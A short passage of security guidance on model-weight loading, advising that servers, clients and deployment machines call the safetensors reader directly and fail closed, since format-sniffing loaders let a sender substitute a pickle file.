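Loading code also needs to enforce the file format. A `.safetensors` extension doesn't guarantee that a file is in that format, and some general-purpose loading functions inspect a file and choose a reader to match, which lets the sender choose pickle. The server, the clients and the machines that run the final model should each call the safetensors reader directly and stop if it fails, instead of trying another format.
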